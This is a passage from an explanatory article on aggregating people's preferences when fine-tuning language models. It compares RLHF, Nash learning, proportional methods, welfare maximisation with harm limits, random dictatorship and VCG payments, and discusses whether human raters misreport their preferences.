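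In this second case, B's supporters can also gain by lying. If all 40 rank C last, C's limit falls from 55 to 15, and B's chance rises from 29% to 40%. Kim and colleagues don't claim that their method is strategyproof, but they prove that a group making up a share w of the population cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2, which is 70% for a group of 40%. The exact maximum depends on how the favourite does against its strongest rival, and here it is 40%.

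The method was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, with 100,000 comparisons drawn in each run. The win rate in the table is how often people would prefer the method's choice to a random film. Proportionality is the probability that the method chooses a film divided by the share of people who rank that film first, taking the lowest value across all films.

| Method | Win rate | Proportionality |
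|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Kim and colleagues, most proportional setting | 59.9% | 0.49 |

Developers can adjust a setting in the method to trade one aim for the other, up to the point where the method matches RLHF on both. In simulations where one group at a time manipulated the process, the group's favourite gained 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and about 0.09 under an intermediate setting of the new method.

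Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. As a baseline, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Win rates here are against the model before fine-tuning.

| Test | New method: win rate | New method: proportionality | DPO: win rate | DPO: proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
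| Favourite colours | 61.6% | 0.09 | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| Level of expertise | 76.1% | 0.14 | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Style | 84.0% | 0.50 | 84.8% | 0.38 |

The gains in proportionality are small except for style. The colour test used 1,000 simulated raters, and GPT-4.1 made the comparisons in the other two tests. These results therefore show that the method can run on a language model, but they don't show how real raters would fare.

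### Welfare as a linear problem

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) start from individual preferences instead of pooled comparisons. They assume that the model will face a known set of two-answer questions, and that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features.

Let t be the model's probability of giving the first answer to a question, minus one half. Compared with a coin toss, a person gains t times the difference between her utilities for the two answers. Her overall gain is the average of these amounts over all questions. Welfare is therefore linear in the values of t, although it depends on the model's internal parameters in complicated ways. Wojtowicz and colleagues combine these values with the features of the answers in a list of numbers called the model's impact. They prove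 that the possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, and that every impact inside it corresponds to a model.

Finding the model with the highest welfare is then a linear problem. As with a sum of utilities over three options, the best solution needs no randomness, so the model always gives the answer with the higher total utility. This solution uses the intensity of people's preferences, which the method infers from how consistently they choose, and it gives participants a reason to exaggerate that intensity.

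The linear form makes it easy to add limits on harm. A developer can require, for example, that nobody does worse than under coin tosses. This has the same effect as giving more weight in the sum to the people who would otherwise fall below the limit. If only one question is disputed, the model would have to toss a coin, since any other behaviour hurts someone. With many questions, it can make up for a person's losses on some by favouring her on others, as vote traders try to do for themselves. A participant could still exaggerate her losses to get the extra weight.

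Two strategyproof methods also fit this framework. One holds a separate vote on each question, in which support for an answer can never reduce its chance of being chosen. The other is random dictatorship, which a single model can imitate by giving each answer as often as the participants would choose it. The model then gives a minority's preferred answer in some conversations, and no single random draw decides how every copy behaves. Both methods use only each person's preferred answer to each question. The 1/k argument does not apply to them because each question has two answers and utilities add up across questions.

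Random dictatorship can still do very badly. Suppose one person gains 10 from the first of two answers and nine others lose 1 each. The first answer is better by 1 in total, but random dictatorship selects it only 10% of the time. Measured relative to a coin toss between the answers, total welfare is −0.4, while the best possible is 0.5. The earlier guarantee of 1/k doesn't apply because utilities measured this way can be negative.

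Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary pooled training can amount to random dictatorship. If labellers always choose the answer they prefer, each has the same influence on every question, and the training questions match those the model later faces, the fitted model has the same effect as asking a randomly drawn labeller each time. This makes it strategyproof. The model gives answers with the fitted probabilities, so an answer with 55% support might appear 55% of the time. Standard RLHF goes on to push the model towards the highest reward, which turns such small leads into near-certainties and restores the incentive to misreport. This difference in how the developer uses the fitted scores explains the apparent conflict with Kleine Buening and colleagues and with the link to Borda's rule.

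These methods were compared on human choices about kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, Moral Machine dilemmas and language model responses. In the language model data, which covered 2,387 participants, the welfare-maximising model, RLHF and random dictatorship each left some participants worse off than coin tosses would have. Limits on harm prevented this but lowered average welfare, mostly because of a few people whom the other methods would have harmed.

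Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare on all four datasets, and it lost less where majorities were larger. Its worst case didn't arise. In the kidney and food data, participants mostly agreed on what mattered and differed in how strongly they felt, while in the other two datasets they often disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against an option. These figures rely on utilities estimated from people's choices, and the language-model test reduced each response to 15 features. But they are the best evidence that a rule that gives people no reason to misreport their preferences can lose much less welfare in practice than the worst-case results suggest.

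### Paying for honest feedback

Payments can give people a reason to report their preferences honestly while still taking into account how strong those preferences are. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several proposals from 2024 that adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction method to fine-tuning. One, by Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, concerns advertisers who want to influence a language model's replies.

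The method chooses the option with the highest reported total and charges each person the amount that her report makes the others lose. In the earlier example, Ann and Alex value a proposal at 12 and 10, and Bob values it at −30. The proposal fails, and Bob pays 22, the total Ann and Alex lose because of him. Exaggerating wouldn't change his payment. If he stood to lose only 20 from the proposal, he could still stop it by claiming a loss of more than 22, but he would then pay 22 to avoid losing 20.

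This suits advertisers, whose stakes are already financial. But when stakeholders have different values, richer people can again pay more for a preference of the same intensity, and Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. They also describe a method by Hao and Duan that uses no payments and gradually gives more weight to the most accurate labellers. That makes sense when questions have right answers, but accuracy is hard to define when people disagree about values.

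### Do real raters misreport?

The case for all these safeguards depends on raters answering strategically, and there is little evidence that they do. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that raters might misreport to promote their own views, but document no instance of it. Kim and colleagues only simulated manipulation. Other researchers study how to train a model when some comparisons are false, but this doesn't show that raters lie either.

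An ordinary paid rater has little reason to misreport her preferences. She supplies a tiny part of the data, rarely knows how others have answered, and may never use the model. An organised group whose members expect the model's decisions to affect them has a stronger motive and can coordinate its answers. Strategic answers would also be hard to detect, because a false comparison looks the same as a sincere one from somebody with unusual tastes.
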